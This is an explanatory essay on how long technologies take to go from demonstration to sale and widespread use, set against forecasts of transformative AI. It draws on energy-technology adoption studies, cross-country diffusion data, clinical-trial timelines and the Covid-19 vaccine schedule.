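# Which technologies will be commercialised before transformative AI: adoption lags, base rates and the GDP trend

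## The stages from laboratory to economic effect, and the question they raise

New technologies usually take years, often decades, to go from a laboratory demonstration to regular sale, from sale to common use, and from common use to an effect that economists can find in national statistics. Transformative AI usually means artificial intelligence that would affect the world on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive, and some think it could come within a few years. If it does, many technologies that engineers have already demonstrated will not be on sale before it arrives, and the world economy may still be growing at the pace of recent decades.

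If transformative AI arrives in 2032, and a certain kind of machine needs at least seven years to go from demonstration to first sale, then only machines demonstrated by 2025 can be on sale by then. A machine first demonstrated in 2027 would reach buyers in 2034 at the earliest, two years too late. In general, a machine is on sale in time if D + L ≤ T, where D is the year of demonstration, L is the number of years from demonstration to first sale, and T is the year transformative AI arrives.

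Both L and T are uncertain. The year 2032 is an assumption, but it has some published support. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives about the same date for the near-complete automation of AI research, which is narrower than transformative AI and would probably come earlier. L could be shorter than past lags, because AI that falls short of being transformative might still speed up design and testing.

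AI risk researchers have argued about this question. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disputed whether the economy would speed up visibly before the most dangerous AI systems arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky seriously suggested AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

### Five stages

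People can disagree by decades about when a technology was "invented", "launched" or "adopted" because they use such words loosely, so it helps to define the stages in order.

1. Demonstration is the first public or documented showing that a technology performs its intended function, whatever it costs and however often it breaks down.
2. Commercialisation is the start of regular sale to paying customers, outside trials. Where the law requires approval, as it does for medicines and airliners, the seller must obtain it first, and the time this takes counts towards the stage.
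3. Adoption is the growth of use among the people or firms that could use the technology. A date for it needs a level, such as a tenth of households.
4. Ubiquity is use by most of those who could use the technology, again with a stated threshold.
5. Measurable economic effect is a change in output or productivity large enough for economists to detect and to trace to the technology.

An adoption lag is the time from a stated starting event to a stated level of use, and a figure for it means little without both. A lag of seven years could run from the first prototype to the first sale, or from the first sale to use in half of all homes.

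A technology can complete one stage and never reach the next. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, first flew in 1969, won its approvals and began carrying paying passengers in 1976. Only two airlines bought it, and supersonic travel was no more common when they retired it in 2003 than when service began.

ChatGPT, by contrast, reached mass use slightly before regular sale. OpenAI released it for free in November 2022, and by a common estimate about 100 million people were using it two months later. OpenAI began selling a subscription only in February 2023. But the two-month lag is for ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, since 2020, and counting from then gives a lag of more than two years for what is arguably the same technology.

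The last stage, a measurable economic effect, may not appear even when everyone uses a technology. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise a paper by Coyle and Poquiz on what official statistics miss, including free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. A free service that saves a billion people ten minutes a day may barely register in those statistics. The same introduction summarises a model by Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation however much AI is available. The result is theoretical, and the conference organisers asked contributors to take transformative AI as given, but it is a reason to doubt that cheap research alone would reduce L to zero.

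### Output, trend and the shape of adoption

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids counting flour once when a baker buys it and again in the price of the bread. To compare years, economists use real GDP, which removes the effect of changing prices. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world.

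Productivity is output per unit of input. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital. Suppose hours worked grow by 1 per cent, the stock of machines and buildings grows by 3 per cent, and labour earns two thirds of national income. Those inputs then account for about 1.7 per cent of growth (two thirds of 1, plus one third of 3). If output grew by 2.7 per cent, the remaining percentage point is growth in total factor productivity, and better technology is one of its main causes.

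The GDP trend is the path output would follow if it kept growing at the average rate of recent decades. World output has been doubling about every 25 years, which is growth of 2.8 per cent a year. If output is 100 today, it would reach about 118 in six years on trend, and about 483 at 30 per cent a year. That difference would be obvious, but smaller changes are harder to interpret. World output shrank in the pandemic year of 2020 and grew fast in 2021, but this was a rebound and not a new trend. A departure from trend means a change in growth too large and too lasting to be ordinary variation, a recovery from recession or a later revision of the data.

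Use of a successful technology, plotted against time, tends to follow a stretched S: slow, then fast, then slow again. At first few people own it and few have seen it work. Later, users show it to other people while the price falls. Towards the end the remaining non-users are the people with least reason to want it. The simplest equation with this shape is the logistic curve, in which the share of potential users who have the technology, F, grows at the rate

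dF/dt = kF(1 − F),

where k sets the overall speed. Growth is fastest when F is one half. On this curve, a technology that takes ten years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent has already spent about five and a half years getting from 1 to 10 per cent. During those years it is on sale, and most people have never met anyone who owns it. The curve describes technologies that caught on, so one can't assume that a product at the bottom of it is on its way up. Concorde stayed at the bottom.

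Forecasters estimating how long the next technology will take often begin with a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 5 of 20 comparable devices went on sale within seven years of their demonstration, the base rate is 25 per cent. Choosing the class is harder than calculating the rate. A household robot could be grouped with kitchen appliances, cars or software, and each choice may give a different answer. A class drawn from famous products also makes success look more likely than it is, because it leaves out everything that worked once in a laboratory but never found a buyer.

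### What counts as transformative AI

The comparison with the industrial revolution comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which explained the priorities of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The phrase is hard to apply. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who came across it misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it was far from obvious what a change on that scale would involve.

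Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the same organisation, quantified this when she spoke to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Growth in world output rose tenfold, from roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to roughly 1 per cent after 1850. By analogy, she takes transformative AI to make growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Growth would rise from today's 2 to 3 per cent a year to about 20 to 30 per cent.

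Other definitions use different growth thresholds. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which real GWP exceeds 130 per cent of its previous peak, so a rebound after a collapse does not qualify. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set a much lower threshold, with total factor productivity growing at least three to five times as fast as its historical rate. If that rate is 1 per cent, the threshold is 3 to 5 per cent, and an economy could cross it while growing far more slowly than Cotra's definition requires.

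A second group of definitions concerns what the systems can do. Christiano has used the term for systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert would have. Karnofsky's longer definition includes AI that can do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the jobs that made up most full-time employment or over half of world wages in 2016. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a similar test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, under which AI is transformative once it passes an "Economic Turing Test" for half of all jobs, weighted by money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) is stricter. It requires machines to do every economically valuable task better than people, so that they would automate all human labour "if implemented".

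Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually a capability term too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Transformative AI need not be so general. Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to cover a system that outperforms people only at, say, reading scientific papers and designing experiments, if it speeds up technology enough. An AGI would also change very little if nobody deployed it.

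Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They describe full automation as also requiring economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The 69-year gap should therefore not be read as an adoption lag. It is better evidence about how people respond to wording than about how long AI would take to spread, since changes of framing within a single definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

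An "automated coder" is a much narrower milestone than AGI or transformative AI. In AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), the term means an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a project trying to build AGI, which is one occupation at a handful of companies. METR points out that changing a single parameter of the model could move the milestone's date from 2028 to 2049. What happens afterwards is also uncertain. In some of AI Futures Project's simulations, AI goes from fully automating AI research to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration dies out and further progress needs more computing power.

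*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show why an acceleration inside AI companies need not reach the wider economy. The model separates a narrow capability, C₁, which improves algorithms, from a broad capability, C₂, which raises economic output, Y. Better algorithms can raise C₁, which improves algorithms further, and under some conditions this loop sustains itself whether or not C₂ keeps pace. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration is plausible in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and parts of mathematics. Automated coders could then be at work for some time while Y stayed on its previous trend.

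Part of the argument about GDP depends only on which of these definitions is used. If transformative AI is defined as arriving in the year that growth reaches 20 or 30 per cent, then GDP must have left its trend by that year. Under a definition based on capability, GDP may or may not have left its trend when transformative AI arrives.

Cotra's definition is closer to a capability definition than to the pure growth definition it resembles. Her written version, quoted in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020), assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so the tenfold acceleration is what would happen under full use. Her forecast is also for the year when training such a system becomes affordable, which comes before anyone can use it. Software could therefore meet the definition while GDP was still on trend. That could not happen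 under the alternative that Kokotajlo criticises more sharply, which dates AI timelines to the first year in which world output doubles.

Capability also does not determine how output behaves afterwards. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the growth models and finds output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive". Much depends on bottlenecks. If a drug needs two years of laboratory work and six years of trials, AI that eliminates the laboratory work shortens the total time by a quarter, and more intelligence in the laboratory cannot shorten it further.

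The choice of definition also moves the deadline in the 2032 example. Suppose that AI systems can do the work of any expert in that year, but that firms take until 2040 to use them widely enough for growth to reach 20 per cent. On a capability definition, a machine with a seven-year lag must have been demonstrated by 2025 to come before transformative AI. On a strict growth definition the deadline is 2033, so many more products will count, even though the events are the same. However, expert-level AI would be available from 2032 to 2040, so a seven-year lag taken from history would be a doubtful guide to that period.

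## How long technologies have taken to reach widespread use

Most successful technologies have taken two to four decades to go from a working prototype to common use. Published averages range from about 20 years to more than 40, largely because researchers start and end their measurements at different events.

### From prototype to common use

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced 13 technologies, from the car to the LED bulb, and divided each history into two phases. The first phase runs from invention, usually the first laboratory test of a prototype, to the first commercial sale or, for power stations, to when the first commercial unit supplies the grid. The second runs from there to "widespread commercialisation", the year when the number of products in use, or the installed generating capacity, first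 reaches 20 per cent of its peak.

The whole process took between 20 years, for the LCD television, and 69 years, for the car. The median was 32 years overall and 18 years for both phases. (The medians of the phases need not add up to the overall median.) The table gives the dates Gross and colleagues chose, each for an early market, and the intervals between them.

| Technology and market | Invention | First sale | 20% of peak | Years to first sale | Years from sale to 20% | Total |
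|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Cash machine, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Lithium-ion battery, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
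| LCD television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| LED bulb, UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | 10 | over 14 | over 24 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 41 | 5 | 46 |
| Grid-connected solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 22 | 18 | 40 |

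The years to first sale are the closest match to L, the lag from demonstration to sale in the 2032 example. Only three of the 13 technologies (the cash machine, the compact fluorescent bulb and the LCD television) reached buyers within seven years, and seven took 18 years or more. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, cite a still longer lag from research by Agarwal and Bayus, in which 30 American product innovations took an average of 30 years to get from invention to commercialisation, and another 14 before sales took off.

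The figure of 69 years for the car is somewhat doubtful. Gross and colleagues date its first sale to 1908, when Ford began producing the Model T, but Bento and Wilson date the start of continuing commercial production to Benz's car of 1888. By that date, the car took three years to reach buyers instead of 23. The 20 per cent threshold for widespread use falls in 1954 because it is measured against the 258 million household vehicles in the United States in 2014, when the number was still growing. But Americans already had 53 million vehicles by 1954, about one for every three people, so the car was probably in widespread use earlier. Gross and colleagues were surprised by the result and attributed it mainly to a century of growth in population and incomes.

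### The first years on sale

Bento and Wilson studied the period just after a technology goes on sale, which they call the formative phase. During this phase, makers are still trying out competing designs, and the suppliers, standards and regulations the product needs are only beginning to appear. To compare this phase across 16 energy technologies, from the steam engine to the mobile phone, they had to decide which events mark its beginning and end.

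They considered three starting events:

- the first significant prototype or demonstration
- the first use outside the laboratory
- the first commercial application that led to continuing production, as opposed to a one-off

They considered five signs for the end point. The two supply signs are the year when cumulative production or capacity reaches 10 per cent of its eventual maximum and the year when the size of a single unit reaches 10 per cent of the largest ever built. The three market signs are a peak or a sharp fall in the number of firms, the steepest one-year fall in cost, and use by 2.5 per cent of potential adopters.

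Their main estimates measure the formative phase from the start of continuing production to the 2.5 per cent mark. They had data on both events for almost every technology, and each date was close to the average of the alternative measures. The phase lasted 22 years on average. Jet airliners took 7 years, mobile phones 14, cars 23 and electric bicycles 35. The stationary steam engine took 85, from 1717 to 1802, and the average for the other 15 technologies is about 18 years.

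Even at the end of those years, 39 out of 40 potential users do not have the product, so it can look like a failure for a decade or two after launch. But the measure helps little in estimating L, because it covers only the time after L ends.

### Arrival in other countries

Economists who compare countries usually measure how long after its invention a technology arrives in each one. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated this for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. (Their 2008 draft had put the figure at 47.)

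Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and split adoption into when a technology arrives in a country and how intensively the country then uses it. Suppose we plot telephone lines, relative to GDP, against time for two countries. If the second country's curve has the same shape but lies 30 years to the right, telephones arrived there 30 years later. If its curve also levels off lower, the country uses telephones less intensively, and waiting longer will not close that gap.

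Records often start after a technology has arrived in a country, so Comin and Mestieri infer the arrival date from the bend in the curve of its use over time. Use grows very fast at first, then more steadily, so if its growth is still slowing sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. The method needs data from the curved part, and it gave plausible and precise estimates for only 65 per cent of country-technology pairs.

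The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 42 years. The lag was 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles, 49 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet. Intensity of use outside the West averaged about half the Western level. Cars, for example, reached the average country 36 years after their invention, but that country uses them only about 27 per cent as intensively as the West, even after allowing for its lower income.

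The 42-year average is a poor guide to when a technology will first go on sale anywhere, since poorer countries dominate the sample. A technology's arrival in a country also does not mean that it is widely used there. The logistic curve fits the share of people who have a technology at all, but Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the curve stops fitting when one measures how much people use the technology. For example, the number of telephone calls can keep growing after every household has a telephone.

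### How the choice of dates changes the answer

Wind power has a lag of 15, 40 or 115 years, depending on which defensible pair of dates one picks.

| Starting event | Ending event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing commercial production in Denmark, 1977 | 2.5% of the potential market, 1992 | 15 years |
| Invention as Gross and colleagues date it, 1957 | 20% of peak Danish capacity, 1997 | 40 years |
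| First wind turbine, 1887 | Steepest fall in cost, 2002 | 115 years |

The shortest and longest estimates both come from Bento and Wilson. The shortest is their main estimate, and the longest is their upper bound, measured from the earliest starting event to the latest ending event on their list. Across all 16 technologies, the main estimates average 22 years and the upper bounds average 75.

The end dates for wind power are only ten years apart, but the start dates span 90 years, so most of the difference between the three lags comes from the choice of starting event. That event may be the first turbine, an invention date 70 years later or the start of continuing production. None of the three totals measures how soon a newly demonstrated machine could be on sale. The 15-year lag begins after the first sale, and the other two include years of spread after it. The relevant interval in Gross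 and colleagues' dates is the 22 years from 1957 to 1979.

For solar power too, the start and end of the first phase both depend on what is counted. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954, but physicists had established the underlying effect, in selenium, in the late 1870s. Bell engineers were using a solar module to power telephone lines in Georgia by 1955, but Gross and colleagues date the first sale to 1991 because they count only commercial units that feed the grid. Their figure of 37 years, from 1954 to 1991, is a fair measure of how long solar took to enter the electricity market, but not of how long it took to find any use.

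### What separates fast cases from slow ones

Products that replace something older seem to spread faster than products that create a new activity. In Gross and colleagues' sample, replacement products took a median of 27 years from invention to widespread commercialisation, and novel consumer products took 35.5. Cathode-ray televisions took 44 years because buyers had nothing to watch until broadcasters built stations, while LCD televisions took 20 because they showed channels that people already watched. But two of the four novel products, the cash machine and the video recorder, took only 22 and 27 years, so there are many exceptions even in this small sample.

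Bento and Wilson tested the same idea by sorting technologies by how much they depended on new infrastructure, institutions or habits. They counted wind turbines, which could feed an existing grid, as ready substitutes, but not the early steam engine. Formative phases averaged 17 years for ready substitutes and 31 years for the others. Bento and Wilson call the result indicative only, because they assigned the categories by judgement and the difference is significant only at the lenient 80 per cent level. The result is even weaker than these caveats suggest, because the slower group has only six members and one of them, the stationary steam engine, took 85 years. Without it, the group's average falls to about 20 years and most of the gap disappears.

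Still, there is good reason to expect some effect, because a technology that needs other inventions cannot spread faster than they do. The steam engine was not useful across several industries until complementary machinery existed, and the car needed roads, fuel stations and mechanics. Gross and colleagues describe a related dispute about how quickly energy transitions can happen. Benjamin Sovacool has argued that they can be quick, citing nuclear power in France and improved cooking stoves in rural China. Arnulf Grubler and his co-authors replied that in most of the quick cases, the new technology replaced an older one, had already been used in other markets or offered adopters obvious benefits.

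The evidence on whether smaller technologies develop faster is mixed. Gross and colleagues found that the four electricity technologies took a median of 43 years from invention to widespread use, against 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. One would expect this difference, because makers of small products can build many versions and learn from each, while power stations are expensive and last for decades, so their owners rarely replace them. But Bento and Wilson found no such pattern in formative phases. Nuclear power, jet aircraft and catalytic cracking (a method of refining oil) are among the largest and fastest technologies in their sample. All three benefited from the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their intellectual property. This suggests that a sufficiently determined buyer can shorten the process even for very large technologies.

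High prices slow adoption. A car cost far more, relative to income, than any other consumer product that Gross and colleagues examined, and many families could not afford one until their incomes rose. In Bento and Wilson's sample, formative phases averaged 42 years for technologies that initially cost more than $1,000 and 25 years for cheaper ones. But the sample had usable prices for only seven technologies, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

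Regulation can stop a technology from spreading altogether. The first large combined-cycle gas turbines, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, went to buyers in Japan and France in 1970. European rules restricted the use of gas for power generation from 1975 to 1990, and Britain's first commercial plant came only at the end of that period. Five years later British capacity had passed 20 per cent of its peak, so a forecast made in 1989 by extrapolating from the previous 40 years would have been badly wrong.

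A feature that speeds up one phase may do little for the other. The compact fluorescent bulb went from invention to sale in five years, but took another 27 to reach a fifth of its peak use in Britain, even though it could directly replace a product in every home. The video recorder took 19 years to go on sale and only eight more to reach the same level of use. Estimates of L should therefore be based on the obstacles between a prototype and a product that a firm can manufacture and sell, rather than on how eagerly people will buy it.

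### Failed and unfinished cases

All of these lags come from technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues chose products that had been adopted widely in at least some markets, and Bento and Wilson chose technologies that had reached a mass market. Comin and Mestieri assume that their 25 major technologies are representative of everything invented over two centuries, which is hard to believe because the list includes electricity, the telephone and the internet. Bento and Wilson mention that governments pushed the breeder reactor and American synthetic fuels towards the market too soon in the early 1980s. Neither has an end date, so they can't be included in an average lag.

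The published figures therefore say how long success took when it came. A forecaster also needs the chance that it comes at all:

P(on sale within n years) = s × F(n),

where s is the share of demonstrated technologies that ever go on sale, and F(n) is the share of those that do so within n years. In the sample of Gross and colleagues, F(7) is 3 out of 13, or 23 per cent. If half of all demonstrated technologies eventually go on sale, the chance for a new one is about 12 per cent. That half is only an illustration, since none of these samples contains the failures from which one could calculate s.

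F(n) may also be too high or too low. The sample leaves out products that went on sale but never spread. Concorde carried its first paying passengers seven years after its first flight, so it would have raised F(7), but it never became common enough to be included. Some firms may launch quickly because they do not realise that the product has no market.

Technologies that had not yet reached the threshold cause a different error. By 2016 LED bulbs were only 0.6 per cent of the bulbs in British homes, so Gross and colleagues could not say how long they would take to reach it. They counted the 24 years since invention as the full lag. Leaving LEDs out would raise the overall median from 32 years to 35.5, but this would also be wrong, because it ignores the fact that the lag exceeds 24 years. Statisticians call such an observation censored and normally record it as "at least 24". The median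 is then 32 if LEDs reached the threshold by 2024, and up to 39 if they took longer.

The reader can see that something is missing for LEDs, but a technology that has spread too slowly to qualify does not appear in the data at all. Suppose that half of the successful technologies invented in every decade take 20 years to spread and the other half take 50. A researcher who collects finished cases in 2015 will find both kinds among the inventions of 1950, with an average lag of 35 years. Among the inventions of 1980, only the fast kind will have finished, with an average lag of 20 years. Lags will seem to have fallen by 15 years, even though the true average is still 35.

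The 20 per cent threshold adds to this illusion. For products that are still spreading, Gross and colleagues use the current number in use in place of the peak. If sales continue to grow, the true threshold is higher and the product reached it later than the table shows. As they point out, this tends to shorten the measured lags of recent products relative to those of obsolete products whose peak is known, such as the cathode-ray television.

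### Whether the lags are getting shorter

The best evidence that lags have shortened is on how long technologies take to arrive in other countries. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than old ones. The trend that Comin and Mestieri fitted to their data implies that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to arrive in a Western country and 79 years to arrive elsewhere, while one invented in 1980 took about 11 and 14 years.

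*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, applied nearly the same method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Among communications technologies, the telephone, invented in 1876, took 51 years to arrive in the average country. The mobile phone took 14 years from the first prototype in 1973, and the second, third and fourth generations of mobile network took 8, 7 and 2 years. These lags appear to shorten steadily from the household telephone to the smartphone, which depends on third- and fourth-generation networks for mobile internet access.

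The evidence for the last part of that series is much weaker than it looks. Fink and colleagues date the three network generations from their commercial launch or first public deployment, but the mobile phone from its prototype, which leaves out any time the networks took to get from demonstration to sale. They also measure adoption of the networks by how many people live within coverage, so a person near a 4G mast counts even without a phone. In all three cases the average arrival date falls within about a year of the first year of data, which suggests that the estimates may partly reflect when the records begin. These networks are the only technologies in the sample from after 1990, and the paper's finding that lags have lately been falling by 5.7 per cent a year, instead of about 0.9 per cent, depends entirely on them.

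Some technologies in the new data were slow to arrive. Solar power took 56 years to reach the average country, electric cars 37 and wind power 23. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but motorists could buy electric cars around 1900. Counting from then would make the lag more than a century.

Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases, which they measured from first continuing production within early markets. They cite some studies of consumer durables that found no reduction in the time before launch or in the time products took to spread, but also Golder and Tellis, who found that sales took off sooner for products introduced after the Second World War.

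These results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different intervals. Ships, telegraphs and multinational companies can bring a finished product to a new country sooner without speeding up its development. In the table from Gross and colleagues, the seven technologies invented before 1960 all took at least 18 years to reach their first sale, and the six invented later took at most 13. The time after first sale differed much less, with a median of 18 years for the older group and about 15 for the newer one. These dates suggest that any speed-up was mainly between prototype and first sale.

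That would matter a lot for L, but 13 cases can't establish it. All four electricity technologies are in the older group, so the comparison is partly between power stations and consumer goods. The car counts as a slow case only if its first sale came in 1908 rather than 1888. And any recent invention that took 30 years to go on sale could not have spread widely enough by 2016 to be in the sample. For a small consumer device, it seems reasonable to give the later cases more weight, which means a lag of 5 to 13 years from prototype to sale. There is no similar reason to shorten the estimate for a new kind of power station.

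### Base rates by type of technology

The table below gives a starting estimate for four reference classes. The figures for consumer devices and energy supply are medians from Gross and colleagues, with the range in brackets. "Consumer devices" is a loose label, since their nine cases include cash machines and batteries. Gross and colleagues count the years of European restriction as part of the gas turbine's second phase, so the ranges for energy supply differ from the dates given earlier.

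There is much less evidence for the other two classes, industrial equipment and software. For industrial equipment, Bento and Wilson's dates give one interval from demonstration to commercial use, that of catalytic cracking, which went from a pilot plant in 1940 to commercial operation in 1942, during wartime. Comin and Mestieri's estimates add some arrival lags, but these measure the time from invention to first use in the average country and include neither a date of first sale nor a level of use. The closest case to software in their data is the internet, which is as much a network of cables and machines as a program. Software's lag from working version to sale is probably short because it needs no factory, but these samples don't measure it.

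| Reference class | Demonstration to first sale | First sale to 20% of peak use | Invention to arrival in the average country | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | no figure | no figure | 6 years (internet) | Very thin: one doubtful case |
| Consumer devices | 12 years (5–26) | 15 years (8–46) | 14 years (personal computer, mobile phone) | Moderate: nine cases, all successes, one unfinished |
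| Industrial equipment | 2 years (one wartime case) | no figure | 13 years (oxygen steel furnace) to 48 years (electric arc furnace) | Thin: no consistent measure |
| Energy supply | 24 years (18–37) | 19 years (18–21) | 47 years (electricity) | Thin: four cases, all successes |

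## Regulatory approval and the time it adds

The need for approval can delay the sale of a working product in three ways. The maker must gather the evidence a regulator demands, such as results from clinical trials, and the regulator must then review it. Anything built in a fixed place may also need permission from local authorities or the electricity grid operator. A faster regulator would shorten only the review, which for medicines is a small part of the total, though people often call all three "regulatory delay".

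Gathering evidence and having it reviewed come before the first sale, so they are part of L, the time from demonstration to sale. A maker goes through both roughly once for each product in each market. Each site needs its own local permission, so that requirement mainly slows the spread of products already on sale.

### How long medicines take

Medicines are the best documented case. A Phase 1 trial tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced 21,143 compounds through trials held between 2000 and 2015, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme. The last column of the table gives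 an earlier industry estimate that they cite for comparison.

| Phase | Median length of one trial | Share moving on, Wong and colleagues | Share moving on, industry estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 years | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 48.6% (recalculated) | 30.7% |
| 3 (to approval) | 3.8 years | 59.0% | 49.6% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 8.3 years (sum) | 13.8% | 9.6% |

The published Phase 2 success rate across all diseases, 58.3 per cent, can't be right. It is identical to the rate for infectious disease, even though cancer programmes make up nearly a third of the total and only 32.7 per cent of them advanced beyond Phase 2. The average across the nine disease groups, weighted by size, is 48.6 per cent.

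Even then, multiplying the three rates gives 19 per cent, not 13.8. The remaining gap comes from programmes that were still running when the data ended. Multiplying assumes that they will do as well as the finished ones, while the 13.8 per cent figure excludes them but includes every early failure, so it may be too low. There is also an error in the other direction, because Wong and colleagues filled in missing early trials for drugs that reached later phases but could not fill in failures that left no record. The industry rates do multiply to 9.6 per cent, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a composite success rate of 10.8 per cent for that year. A chance of 10 to 14 per cent therefore seems reasonable for a typical programme. The rate varies by field, from 3.4 per cent for cancer drugs to 33.4 per cent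 for vaccines against infectious diseases.

The 8.3 years in the table is only a rough total, because a phase often contains several trials, which can overlap or have gaps between them. Wong and colleagues added up the phases within each disease area and found medians of 5.9 to 7.2 years outside cancer and 13.1 years for cancer. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median for all of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the same series stood at 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, so there is no sign of a steady fall. Slow enrolment and the gaps between trials account for part of this, and the IQVIA Institute found that the gaps had grown by three months.

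The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a new drug within about a year of the application, or eight months if it grants priority review. An instant decision would therefore shorten a ten-year development and approval process by only about a year.

These figures let us estimate s, the share of candidates that ever go on sale. We had no such estimate for the technologies in the previous section. If s is 10 to 14 per cent and half the successes take ten years or less, a programme entering Phase 1 today has a 5 to 7 per cent chance of approval within ten years. Its chance of approval by 2032 is much smaller, so nearly all the new medicines on sale by then will be ones already in human trials today.

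However, a drug entering Phase 1 has not been demonstrated in the sense used here, because nobody yet knows whether it works in patients. If a successful Phase 2 trial counts as the demonstration, L falls to about five years and s rises to between 50 and 60 per cent.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Both sides of the debate about AI and growth cite the Covid-19 vaccines. One side points out that the vaccines went from design to authorisation in under a year, when ten years is normal. The other replies that the design took days, and that nearly all the remaining time went on steps that faster thinking could not have sped up. The dates for Moderna's vaccine support both claims.

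| Event | Date | Days since design |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna and US government scientists settle the design | 13 January 2020 | 0 |
| First dose in a Phase 1 trial | 16 March 2020 | 63 |
| Phase 3 begins | 27 July 2020 | 196 |
| First Phase 3 results | 16 November 2020 | 308 |
| Application to the FDA | 30 November 2020 | 322 |
| Emergency authorisation | 18 December 2020 | 340 |
| All American adults eligible for a Covid-19 vaccine | 19 April 2021 | 462 |
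| Half of American adults fully vaccinated, with any vaccine | 25 May 2021 | 498 |
| Full FDA approval | 31 January 2022 | 749 |

Pfizer and BioNTech were slightly quicker. Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December 2020 and gave the first dose outside a trial six days later. About half of the world's population had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine by November 2021.

The review shrank the most, to 18 days, because FDA staff worked on little else and an emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval. The companies also started each phase before the previous one had finished, and governments paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The trials produced answers quickly because so many people were catching the disease, and they could have run for much longer if infections had been rarer. Moderna's first analysis needed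 only 95 infections among some 30,000 volunteers, and 90 of them were in the placebo group.

But the companies still ran every phase of human testing. Volunteers had to wait four weeks between doses, and the FDA wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of them. Human trials up to the application took 259 of the 340 days. If the design and the first batch had taken no time, Moderna would have finished at most 63 days earlier.

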